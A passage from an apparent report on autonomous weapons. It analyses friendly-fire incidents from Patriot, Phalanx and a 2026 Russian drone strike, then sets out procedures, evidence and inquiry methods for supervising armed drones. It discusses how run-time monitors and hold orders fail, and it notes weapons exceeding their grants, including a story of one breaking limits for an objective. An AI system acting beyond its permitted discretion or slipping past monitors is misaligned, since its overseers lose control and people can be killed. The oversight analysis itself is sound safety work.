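The F/A-18 case is again a misidentification, whichever account is right. On Hawley's account, the system also had more discretion than anyone intended. Once it had classified a target, only standby kept it from firing, and a routine order to prepare took it out of standby. The system did what its settings allowed, so it disobeyed nobody. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten press report, says the investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gives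 no details.

Afterwards the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too fast for controllers to do that, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. The Air Force had gone from giving the batteries too much discretion to giving them almost none. The change did no harm because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot had been protecting.

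### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, though dividing its figure of 41,000 flights by nine missiles gives about 4,600. With so many friendly flights per missile, most of what even a good classifier flagged as enemy would be friendly, as the base-rate calculation showed.

The number of batteries made things worse. About 60 fire units were watching the sky, and the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been

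60 × 41,000 = 2.46 million

opportunities for a mistake. At a rate of one wrongful shot per million observations, two or three shootings would be expected. The real number of observations isn't known, but the arithmetic explains how a rare fault can kill people within 30 days. Testers would need about three million independent trials without an error to show that the rate was below one in a million.

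The board also found that the encrypted identification system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board could not understand why the problem had never received enough support to be fixed permanently. It wanted the system fixed and safe corridors created for returning aircraft. A corridor limits where a battery may fire, so it would protect an aircraft even if its transponder had failed without the pilot knowing.

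The same automation also protected people. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of the interceptions as successful and the ninth as probably successful, and none of the missiles caused casualties or damage. A fair judgement of the automatic mode has to count the soldiers those missiles might have killed. But engaging nine such missiles in 30 days doesn't show that the batteries had to stay in automatic mode the whole time.

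Accounts differ on how often Patriot made mistakes. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25%, while Hawley counts two among 11, or 18%. The difference is an incident two days after the loss of the Tornado, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, though nobody was hurt. Since Patriot did not fire, two in 11 is the better measure of its mistakes, and it matches the board's count of nine missiles and two aircraft.

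### The guns at sea and in South Africa

The US Navy's Phalanx gun can search for, select and fire at targets by itself. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired missiles at the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that confuse a missile's radar. A nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun locked on to the chaff and fired. Some of its rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was seriously hurt.

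Jarrett's crew had let the gun choose its target and when to fire, because a missile that close leaves only seconds to respond. The gun mistook a cloud of chaff for a missile. As with the Tornado, giving the weapon less discretion would also have helped. If the crew had blocked fire in the Missouri's direction, the gun could have made the same mistake without hitting the ship. But the block would also have kept the gun from firing at a real missile approaching from that side.

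In October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa's Northern Cape, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired at soldiers nearby, killing nine. The press initially suspected its computer, but the defence minister later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure. This was a breach caused by a fault, since the crew had not permitted the gun to fire at their own side.

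The case is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than its frequent citation suggests, because it isn't clear that the gun was choosing targets when it fired. If a part broke and let the barrels swing, better target recognition would not have helped, but a metal stop limiting how far the gun could turn might have saved the soldiers.

### Shootings in which people decided

Having a person make the decision, which the Patriot cases might seem to call for, does not always prevent such errors. On 22 December 2024, people made the decision when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the group. The F/A-18 was equipped to refuel other aircraft, and its crew ejected and survived.

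The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's investigation. The ship's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The pilot thought the ship's missile was heading for a Houthi drone or cruise missile until it changed course towards the jet.

The mistake closely resembles the one that killed the Tornado's crew. In both cases, people who expected missiles mistook a friendly aircraft for one. The six classes describe what a weapon does with its permissions, and the Gettysburg's missile had no permission to choose a target. If we apply the classes to the ship's crew instead, the mistake is a misidentification. Requiring a human decision would therefore not have been enough to prevent the loss of the Tornado, and the people who fired on it also had a chance to hold fire.

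Operators can make mistakes even when a weapon system gives them correct information. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. As Ding recounts, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times.

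Neither case shows that a machine would have done better. Ships' crews have also looked at many friendly aircraft and held fire, but nobody investigates those decisions. Comparing people with automatic systems would require the error rates of both in similar conditions, which can't be calculated from these incidents because they include only the errors.

### The drone sent to a petrol station

The most recent case is also the least certain. On 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. The main source is a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, and Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* sets out its findings. The drones sent no radio signals and had no link to their operators, who had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. As one approached,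 its software apparently selected a target, most likely the propane tanks.

The weapon missed its target. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building beside the station. It struck the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. Outlook India (2026) notes that Ukraine's state news agency had first reported two deaths and nine injuries.

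The operators chose the place, but the software seems to have chosen what to attack and when. No one could correct the drone or stop the attack after launch.

The drones had cameras but no antennas for remote control, which suggests that nobody was steering them. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone does not prove that a drone picked its target, because it could have been following a route programmed in advance. Stronger evidence that the software made the choice comes from a small Nvidia computer that Ukrainian specialists found on such drones. It was unencrypted, so they could read its stored pictures of terrain and its code, which they said showed that the software had been trained to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks.

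But the two drones that the New York Times reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that the investigators also analysed wreckage from the 6 July attack, and that this and other wreckage from the city pointed to the same kind of computer. That makes it likely that the drone had such software, but it is weaker evidence for what the software was aiming at in the last seconds, so the propane tanks remain only the most likely target.

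Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officers, officials and specialists, who had direct access to the wreckage but also an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. Outlook India found no public Russian confirmation. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that if the findings hold, these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with this kind of targeting.

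The accounts also leave open whether the drone was an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Hindustan Times reports that the operators sent it to an area without designating a target, while The Insider reports that they directed it to a specific petrol station. If the station was the target and the software only picked a point to hit within it, an operator had selected the target and the drone was closer to a homing missile. If the station was only a place to search for anything the software had been trained to recognize as a target, the software selected the target.

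No evidence suggests that the drone disobeyed an order. Its makers had apparently trained it to attack propane tanks, and its operators sent it where there were some. Local services quoted by Rzeczpospolita said the targets of such attacks included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks. Missing the tanks was a failure in the Pentagon's sense, because the drone did not perform as intended, but flying into a wall while attacking a permitted target is not disobedience.

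Of the six classes, an over-wide grant fits this case best, though only provisionally. The operators sent a drone that could recognise tanks into a city and had no means of calling it off when people were nearby. The classification could change if they had limited the drone to the station's own grounds, because the explosion next door would then be outside the permitted area and count as a breach through fault. It could also change if they accepted the deaths of people near the station, because the grant would then be as wide as they meant it to be, and the fault would be in their intent. Nobody outside the Russian forces knows what result the operators wanted.

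The classification only compares an act with what the commander permitted and wanted, so an attack can count as a proper use of discretion and still be a war crime. A petrol station may be a lawful target if it supplies an army, but software that recognises propane tanks has no information about who buys the fuel, so somebody has to find that out before launch.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, an enemy drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* that an American drone had been returning to the base at the same time. Two unnamed officials said that the defenders might have confused the drones, and that they therefore did not try to shoot the attacker down.

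If this is what happened, people mistook an enemy target for a friendly one and did not fire, the reverse of the mistake at the Patriot batteries. It would show the risk of withholding fire whenever a target might be friendly, a risk the Air Force accepted in Iraq after the loss of White's aircraft.

However, the evidence is too weak to establish that the defenders mistook the enemy drone for a returning friendly one. The officials were passing on preliminary accounts a day after the attack, before any inquiry could have tested them. They also said that the enemy drone flew in at low altitude, so the defenders may never have detected it. In that case, the cause would be a gap in radar coverage, and a better rule for telling friend from enemy would not have helped.

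### How many weapons left their limits

| Case | Who or what chose the target | Time to decide | Class that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Missouri, 1991 | The gun | Probably seconds | Misidentification |
| Tornado, 2003 | Software classified it; the crew fired | About a minute | Misidentification, with a profile that was too wide |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Software classified it; accounts of the launch differ | Probably seconds | Misidentification, perhaps with an over-wide grant |
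| South Africa, 2007 | Apparently nobody | None | Breach through fault |
| Tower 22, 2024 | The defenders did not fire | Unknown | Failure to fire; cause uncertain |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The crew | Unknown | Misidentification by people |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | The drone, apparently | None for a person | Over-wide grant, provisionally |

Five cases remain after excluding Tower 22 and the Gettysburg, where people made the choice. Only the South African gun clearly acted outside the discretion it had been given, and the reported cause was mechanical. Three of the others were misidentifications, and in the Zaporizhzhia strike the weapon seems to have been given too much discretion. No weapon in these five cases exceeded its discretion in pursuit of an objective, as the one in Colonel Hamilton's imagined story did.

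Seven incidents are far too few to estimate how common each class is, and they are not a fair sample, because in each one somebody died or a force hit its own ship or aircraft, which is hard to keep secret. A force would have little reason to announce a strike like the one on the enemy lorry beyond the northern edge. The older weapons also followed rules that engineers had written, so they had not learned to break a limit for a higher score. Their record is therefore little evidence of how often a weapon with learned steering would cross a boundary to reach a target.

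The cases are more useful for deciding where to look for a remedy. In three of them, the Missouri, the Tornado and Zaporizhzhia, giving the weapon less discretion could plausibly have prevented the harm. By Hawley's account, the same is true of the F/A-18, because a launcher in semi-automatic mode would have waited for an operator's approval. But if Central Command's version is right, people who believed the false track would have approved the launch anyway.

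The Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the weapon's crew had permission to fire at one. A run-time monitor reading the same data would therefore have approved the launch.

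## Telling, during the engagement, whether the weapon is within its orders

When a wrong shot gets past every automatic check, only the people supervising the weapon can prevent the next one. They usually suspect a problem when the weapon fires at a time or place they didn't expect. They then have seconds to judge whether it used its discretion properly, made a mistake within it or exceeded it, and to decide whether to let it continue.

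### What to do after a surprising shot

On the road mission, the operator should stop the drone before trying to explain the shot, because a lorry that gets away may turn up again further along the road. The commander can give her this procedure:

1. Order the drone to hold fire, and watch whether it acknowledges the order and stops.
2. Compare the place, time and number of the shot with the written order.
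3. Look at the picture of the target and at the label the software gave it.
4. Check whether the drone gave notice before it fired.
5. Find out what a separate sensor shows.
6. Look for the same behaviour in the other drones, and extend the hold to them if it appears.
7. Let the drone resume, narrow its grant, recall it or disable it.

Software with a copy of the order can do step 2 in under a second. Steps 3 to 6 need a person, and at five seconds each they take 20 seconds. A drone fires after three seconds of steady readings and its missile flies for five, so without the hold it could hit another vehicle before the operator finished step 4.

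If a warship's gun fires a surprising shot during a missile attack, the operator should let it keep firing while she runs the checks, unless the shot went towards a friendly ship or aircraft. In the earlier example of four missiles 12 km away, the crew had 18 seconds for all their decisions, so they could lose the ship during a 20-second pause.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
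| Area, measured from outside the weapon | A shot beyond the edge is a breach | Whether a shot inside the edge hit the right thing |
| Time | A shot after the deadline is a breach | Whether an earlier shot was a mistake |
| Shots used | A shot above the quota is a breach | Whether the permitted shots were good ones |
| Target class | A wrong label points to misidentification | Whether the commander wanted a correctly labelled target hit |
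| Notice before firing | Missing notice makes a mistake or a fault more likely | Whether the weapon sent no notice or the radio lost it |
| Separate sensor | Disagreement points to misidentification or a false position | Whether two sensors that agree share a weakness |
| Other weapons with the same software | A repeated error points to the software, the order or interference across the area | Whether a weapon that errs alone is broken or just met an unusual vehicle |

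Some checks become more useful when the operator compares two readings. If a ground radar shows that a drone was 2 km beyond the eastern edge of its area when it fired, she should check the position the drone reported. If that position was inside the area, the drone's receiver was faulty or somebody was sending it false signals. If it was also outside, the navigation was working, and the problem lies in the steering program or in the monitor that should have blocked the shot.

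The same comparison works for targets. If the picture shows a bus but the label reads "military lorry", the software has misidentified it. If the label reads "bus" and the drone fires anyway, the shot is a breach.

The last check in the table can make a defect in all six drones look like a problem with one. Suppose the software mistakes timber lorries for missile launchers, and each of the other five drones has a 20% chance of meeting a timber lorry in the next ten minutes. The chance that none of them meets one, and so that only the first drone shows the defect in that time, is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

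If a weapon is given too much discretion, an attack its commander would regret can pass every check. The army lorry carrying captured soldiers was in the right place at the right time and had the right label. Only somebody who knew what the commander wanted could tell from the picture that she would regret attacking it, so the operator needs to know the mission's purpose as well as its limits.

### A missing message

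Suppose on another day the commander lets the drones choose which lorries to attack while the link works. Each drone normally sends a notice a few seconds before it fires, so that the operator can stop it. One drone fires, but the operator has received no notice.

In this invented example, 90% of shots are proper uses of discretion, 8% are misidentifications and 2% result from a fault or interference. The notice is missing for 2% of proper shots, for instance because a hill blocks the radio. It is missing for 30% of misidentifications, because a doubtful match may reach the threshold only at the last moment. It is missing for 60% of shots caused by a fault or interference, because the same problem often affects the transmitter.

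| Cause | Shots per 1,000 | Of these, without notice | Share of all shots without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper use | 900 | 18 | 33% |
| Misidentification | 80 | 24 | 44% |
| Fault or interference | 20 | 12 | 22% |

This calculation applies Bayes' rule using whole numbers. The missing notice makes a fault or interference 11 times as likely as before, but that is still the least likely of the three causes. An operator who assumed a fault or interference whenever a drone sent no notice would be wrong nearly four times in five.

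She can still justify stopping it. There is now a 67% chance that something went wrong, and if half of such problems would also spoil the next shot, the chance that the next shot is wrong is about 33%. Stopping has the lower expected loss if

q > M / (W + M),

where q is the chance that the next shot is wrong, and W and M are again the harms from a wrong shot and a missed target. With W ten times M, as before, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. Before the notice went missing, q was only 5%, so the drone could carry on. At 33% it should stop. For a warship's gun, a missed missile might be ten times as bad as a wrong shot. The threshold is then 91%, and the operator should let the gun continue.

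Real estimates would be less precise. If a force had seen only 20 shots caused by faults or interference, 12 of them without notice, the true share without notice could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The 22% in the table could then be as low as 15% or as high as 28%. But q stays above 30% either way, so the operator can decide to stop the drone without a good estimate of how faults behave.

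A second sign narrows down the cause further. Suppose another drone's camera shows a civilian vehicle where the missile hit, and that this happens after 5% of proper shots (because the second camera is wrong), 80% of misidentifications and 40% of faults. The chances of a proper shot, a misidentification and a fault then become 4%, 77% and 19%. These figures don't hold if one jammer both blocked the notice and spoiled the second drone's picture, because the two signs would no longer be independent.

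### What the order to stop reveals

Ordering the drone to stop can prevent another wrong shot, and its response is evidence about the cause of the first. A drone that is acting within the discretion it was given, or has only misidentified a vehicle, will stop because its receiver and firing circuit still work. A drone that continues has lost its link, has a fault or is under interference.

The operator can give the order in two forms. A hold suspends permission to fire until she lifts it, after which the drone has only the permissions loaded before launch. A final stop, the order in line 9 of the road mission, ends those permissions for the rest of the flight. Both forms test the drone in the same way.

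To continue the example of the missing notice, suppose that while the link works, 98% of drones obey an order to stop if the last shot was proper or a misidentification, but only half obey if it came from a fault or interference. While the link is jammed, no drone receives the order, so they all carry on.

| Cause of the surprising shot | Before the order | Drone stops | Drone carries on, link working | Drone carries on, link jammed |
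|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper use | 33% | 37% | 5% | 33% |
| Misidentification | 44% | 50% | 7% | 44% |
| Fault or interference | 22% | 13% | 88% | 22% |

If the drone carries on after the operator orders it to stop, and the link is working, she can be fairly confident that something is wrong with it. If the link is jammed, she can't tell whether the drone is broken, under enemy interference, or sound but not receiving the order, because a sound drone would also carry on.

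Stopping is also only limited evidence that the weapon is within its orders. A drone navigating by false satellite signals may have a working receiver, and it will hold fire on request while still computing its position wrongly. The operator should therefore finish the other checks before she lifts the hold.

To use the test, she has to know whether the order arrived. The acknowledgement should come from the part of the drone that controls the firing circuit, because a radio could confirm an order that never reaches that part. It also needs authentication, or an enemy could forge it. If the drone acknowledges the order and fires again two seconds later, a lost link can't explain the shot. A missile released before the order arrived doesn't count against the drone, even if it lands five seconds afterwards.

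Some weapons let an operator abort a missile in flight. Hawley's account of how Patriot crews make decisions shows that Patriot is one of them. After the F/A-18 shooting in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight, because the crew did what they had been trained to do. Under the procedure above, an officer would at least know beforehand which signs should lead to an abort.

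### Holding fire, narrowing, recalling or disabling

| Action | When it helps most | Danger under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The cause is unknown | Real targets get through during the pause |
| Narrow the grant | The weapon mistakes one kind of object or fires in a risky direction | The enemy attacks through the gap |
| Recall | Navigation works but target recognition doesn't | The weapon leaves what it was protecting, and its own side may take it for an attacker |
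| Disable | The weapon ignores other orders | Nobody can restart it in time, or it falls on whatever is below |

A hold is the quickest remedy and the easiest to reverse, but an enemy can exploit it. On the road mission, an order received before the link fails still applies afterwards. If the enemy uses a decoy to provoke a hold and then starts jamming, the operator can't lift the hold, and the drones remain barred from firing. The commander could make each hold expire after two minutes, but a drone with a real fault would then regain permission to fire.

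An order meant for another purpose can lift a hold. By Hawley's account, a routine order to get ready ended the Patriot crews' standby in 2003. The order that restores permission to fire should therefore have no other use.

Narrowing works well against misidentification. The operator can raise the match threshold from 0.90 to 0.97, or remove missile launchers from the profile if the drone is mistaking timber lorries for them. Narrowing doesn't help if the drone has a false position, because it would apply the smaller area to the same wrong coordinates. On a warship, the crew could block the gun from firing across a 30° sector that contains a friendly ship, but an enemy who noticed the gap could send every missile through it.

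If a recalled drone's satellite position is wrong by 2 km, it may return to the wrong place, perhaps flying over troops who are expecting an attack. Even a drone that returns correctly can confuse the people at the base. Officials initially suspected that this had happened at Tower 22 in Jordan.

Disabling the drone is the last resort on the road mission, because without power it may crash into a farmhouse with two missiles on board. Cutting the electricity to a ship's gun is safer for people nearby and works even if the software doesn't respond to any command, but it leaves the ship without the gun. The Department of Defense's directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, and the department's ethical principles call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The commander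 still has to decide when losing the weapon is worse than keeping it in action.

Operators can also intervene too readily. Hawley warns that operators who trust the automation too little may not give it the freedom it needs when many missiles arrive at once, and may be overwhelmed themselves. A procedure that stops the gun after every surprise would create the same risk, so on a ship the list of reasons to stop should be short.

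### How well people supervise

The procedure assumes that somebody is paying attention when the drone fires. After the Patriot shootings, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the problem in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email led to Hawley's investigation. Hawley concluded that people are very poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, because they notice trouble late and take time to work out what is happening. He considers a weapon with a badly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice.

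Patriot's design made this worse because its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The Army later taught crews how to query the system and test its classification of a target, which resembles steps 3 and 5 of the procedure. But as of 2017, Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He wanted longer training built around difficult cases and less reliance on rote drills. His evidence comes from experience rather than controlled experiments, so it can't show how many mistakes better training would prevent.

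Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, either by following its wrong advice or by failing to act because it raised no alarm. In the study *Automation*, participants were 83.68% accurate without a decision aid and 88.67% accurate with one that was itself about 88% reliable, so people with the aid did hardly better than the aid would have done alone. If their own mistakes had been independent of the aid's, person and aid would both have been wrong on only about 2% of events (0.16 × 0.12), so participants had a chance to catch most of the aid's errors. The study also found that having the aid caused failures to act, which matters here because a drone that misidentifies a bus raises no alarm.

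In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether future officers follow wrong advice. They showed 236 West Point cadets pictures of aircraft and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

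In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. But these percentages include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate from their model that about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed the advice when it was wrong. Military training may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets took the test three years after the public, when people their age had more experience of AI.

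The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust of the machine, because the comparison seems to include trials in which a cadet was already right and had nothing to change. The cadets did 236 × 5 = 1,180 easier trials, about 44% of them (roughly 519) with AI advice, and the comparison covers 516, nearly all of those. The experiment also couldn't test failures to act without an alarm, so it provides little evidence about whether cadets would notice a wrong shot that nobody pointed out to them.

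A little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while over-reliance appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study compared different people rather than following anyone through training, but it is a reason to doubt that a one-day course would make a good supervisor. Reliable equipment can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors from over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be least watchful with the drones that have the best record.

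### How many weapons one person can watch

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had one operator at a time manage four simulated armed drones, with four levels of automated help. At the highest level, the software acted unless the operator objected. This gave the best results on several measures, but the drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. A commander should give the friendly targets more weight than the saved time, unless she is in the warship's position.

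The largest delays occurred when operators didn't realise that a drone needed attention. Mitchell and colleagues inferred that the number of vehicles one person can supervise has a clear upper limit, because somebody still has to keep track of events.

A later trial seems to point the other way. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. In November 2021, at an Army training site at Fort Campbell, they measured the workload of two trained commanders who took shifts directing a swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality headset. Their algorithm estimated that the commander was overloaded in only 3.2% of 12,181 readings, and the commanders completed their missions.

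The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that one person could diagnose a wrong shot by one robot in 100. The robots recognised hostile and civilian objects from easy-to-read printed tags, so misidentification was much less of a problem than on a real road. The commander also gave most orders to groups rather than to single robots. Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that overload was frequent, "but just for a few minutes at a time". That is a long time when a drone can complete an attack in eight seconds. Even 3.2% of the 40-minute road mission is 77 seconds, and the overload would probably come when several drones were attacking at once.

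The number of drones can also change suddenly, for instance when a group regains contact. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Their accuracy changed little when the number of drones changed by two, but fell when it jumped by eight or more. After a small decrease, people still reported a heavier workload than the new number would normally cause. The researchers acknowledge that software could do this monitoring. Diagnosing a wrong shot is harder, so an operator may well need a pause before she takes charge of drones that have just regained contact.

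### Displays and explanations

The Department of Defense's directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, that show the weapon's status, and that clearly distinguish what the operator must do from what the weapon will do. For the road mission, the most useful item may be a line showing whether each drone is applying its rules for a working link or for a lost one. Without it, the operator could mistake a permitted shot for a breach.

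Showing operators more information doesn't always help. In the experiment with four drones, the worst results came from a display that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them, because it led operators to try to perfect all four drones' schedules when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes. Hunt and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that heat maps and other visual summaries of a whole swarm can reduce workload, but operators often still need to see single vehicles to diagnose faults. *GURU* (2026) describes an interface that provides such detail, including each vehicle's own observations, the messages it has received and its predicted path. Nobody could read all that for six drones in 20 seconds, so the display could instead show a simple status line for each drone and open a drone's details when it fires unexpectedly.

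The evidence is mixed on whether it helps for the software to explain why it fired. Kahn and colleagues draw on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people engage critically with the machine's answer and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A display could prompt that independent check by hiding the drone's label until the operator has said what she sees in the picture. She would lose a second or two, which is acceptable once the drone is holding fire.

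### The road mission with a link

At 14:00 the six drones reach the road. At 14:09 the operator releases a shot from drone 1, which destroys an army lorry.

At 14:16 drone 3 fires, although the operator has released nothing. She orders all six drones to hold, and they acknowledge within two seconds. Radar and drone 3's own report both place it well inside the area. The picture shows an army lorry in a column of three, heading for the front, with no civilians near it. The status line shows that a hill had cut drone 3 off for 14 seconds before it fired. After ten seconds it had switched to the rules for a lost link, which allowed it to choose one lorry by itself. The conditions in those rules had then held for three seconds, so the shot was within the grant. At 14:18 the operator lifts the hold and sends drone 3 higher, where the hill won't block its radio.

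At 14:24 she releases a shot from drone 2 at a lorry that her display shows 800 m inside the eastern edge. Radar shows the explosion 700 m beyond that edge, close to the commander's own infantry. Drone 2 still reports a position inside the area, and drone 4 now has a similar error of 1.5 km. The similar errors suggest that somebody is transmitting false satellite signals. The operator orders a final stop. An automatic recall could send the drones to the wrong place, so she steers drones 2 and 4 home by the landmarks in their cameras.

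She had approved drone 2's shot, which breached its orders, but not drone 3's, which was within them. Her approval was therefore a poor guide to whether a shot was within orders, and she could sort out both cases only because the link was working.

### The road mission without one

Suppose jamming starts at 14:12. Ten seconds later, drones 5 and 6 turn for home and the other four begin choosing their own targets. At 14:16 a soldier on a distant hill reports an explosion on the road. The operator sends an order to stop and gets no answer. At 14:19 the soldier reports another explosion.

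Few of the seven checks help her. The time is within the order, two shots are within the quota of four, and the soldier thinks both explosions were inside the area. She has no picture, no label and no second camera. The missing notice isn't evidence either, because jamming blocks notices whatever the cause of the shot. If 90% of shots before the jamming were proper uses of discretion, her best estimate for these two is still 90%, and the failure to stop doesn't change it.

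She can learn something only if a drone breaks a limit in a way that people on the ground can see. Permission to fire ends 15 minutes after the loss of contact, so an explosion at 14:30 would be a breach whether or not any drone had received her order. So would a fifth explosion from the drones, or one beyond the eastern edge. A commander who expects jamming has good reason to choose limits like these. But she can't detect a misidentification this way unless the soldier is close enough to see whether the burning vehicle is an army lorry or a milk tanker.

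Trials without a communications link offer little help. *GURU* cites tests, reported in 2019 by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. The tests are evidence that aircraft can continue a shared task without communications, but not that the commander could have noticed one of them attacking the wrong thing. Hepworth and colleagues list monitoring the situation and progress among the functions of mission command, and a commander can't do this for drones that can't send her information.

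If contact returns at 14:25, the rules for a working link apply again. The drones then can't fire until the operator releases a shot, which gives her time to go through their reports one at a time. Until contact returns, the only protection against a wrong shot is what the commander had her staff load before launch.

The commander's most important choice at that stage is whether the drones may keep attacking when they lose contact. If they must hold fire, a working drone can't fire at a misidentified target during the jamming, and an explosion after the first ten seconds would be a sign of a breach. But the enemy could then end the mission by switching on a jammer. If the drones may continue, as on this Tuesday, the ammunition lorries face up to four more attacks, and nobody can tell a proper shot from a mistake until contact returns or somebody reaches the wreck. She can accept that for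 15 minutes on a quiet road, but on market day she should order the drones to hold fire whenever they lose contact.

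## After the engagement: finding the cause and who answers for it

During the mission, the operator only has to decide, within seconds, whether to stop a drone. A later inquiry has weeks, and it has to establish why the drone fired and who answers for the result.

In one version of the road mission, jamming began at 14:12 and a soldier on a distant hill reported an explosion at 14:19. That version could have ended badly in either of two ways. In the first, drone 2 hit a timber lorry inside the area and killed its driver. In the second, the soldier had misjudged the distance. Drone 1 had followed an army lorry 600 m past the area's northern edge, and the blast killed two farmers after headquarters had told them the ground there was safe.

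States have a duty to investigate possible war crimes, but Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* points out that the law of war doesn't specify how to investigate or what evidence to collect. Critics have often accused states of concluding too readily that a harmful strike was an accident when the cause was systemic. The commander's order may be the cause, so someone outside her staff should lead the inquiry.

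### From the wreck to the cause

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) rehearsed such an inquiry in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out an accident with a harmless wearable robot. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, compared their testimony with the robot's log, and tried to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat.

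On the road mission, investigators first secure the records, because switching a drone back on may overwrite them. They copy the memory of all six drones and save the radar tracks, the radio log and whatever the operator's screen showed. They also check that each drone was running the approved software by comparing its checksum with the approved version's. A checksum is a short number computed from the whole program, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program.

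Next they compare the shot with the written order, line by line. In the first ending, radar places the target inside the area, drone 2 had one shot, and its log shows a match of 0.93 with a military vehicle in a column of three. The shot met every line of the order, so it was inside the grant. In the second ending, the wreck lies 600 m beyond the edge of the area, so the shot was outside the grant even if it met every other line.

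The investigators then replay the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software, on the same type of computer. The replay should reproduce the command to fire. If it doesn't, either the records are incomplete or the cause lies outside the software, such as a short circuit in the missile's release.

Once the replay works, they can change one input at a time and see what tips the decision. The first ending might give these results:

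| Change to the recorded scene | Match | Does the drone fire? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | Yes |
| Glare removed | 0.92 | Yes |
| Long load removed | 0.41 | No |
| Two army lorries ahead removed | 0.93 | No, because there is no column |

The long load made the lorry look like a missile launcher, and the driver happened to be stuck behind two army lorries. A civilian can therefore meet the commander's column requirement by accident.

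Changing one input at a time can miss a cause. If the glare and the load would each push the match above 0.90 without the other, removing only one leaves the match above 0.90, and neither appears to be a cause. Investigators then have to test pairs, which for ten inputs means 45 more replays. An edited picture may also be unlike anything in the software's training data, so a real picture of the same lorry without its load is better evidence.

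In the second ending, the replay shows that the steering program had the right position and requested the shot anyway. The run-time monitor should have blocked it, but the log contains no check of the area. Two weeks earlier, the maker had sent out an update that let the drones glide, and the monitor didn't check the area while a drone was gliding. When the investigators replay the flight with the motor on, the monitor blocks the shot.

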